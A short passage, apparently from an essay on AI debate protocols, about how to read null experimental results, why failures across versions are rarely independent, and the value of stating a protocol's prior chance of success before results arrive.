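A second null, from a different version tested at 95% power, would lower the probability to about 28% if the two versions' chances of success were independent. They rarely are, because studies often share questions, writers or models, so one flaw could have spoiled both studies.

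Supporters of a protocol can misuse this reasoning by deciding after every null that the version tested never had much chance of working. They should state $q$ before the results arrive, just as researchers should state the margin. Paul Christiano came close to doing this in 2022, when he said in advance that a failure of multi-turn debates should significantly change people's views.
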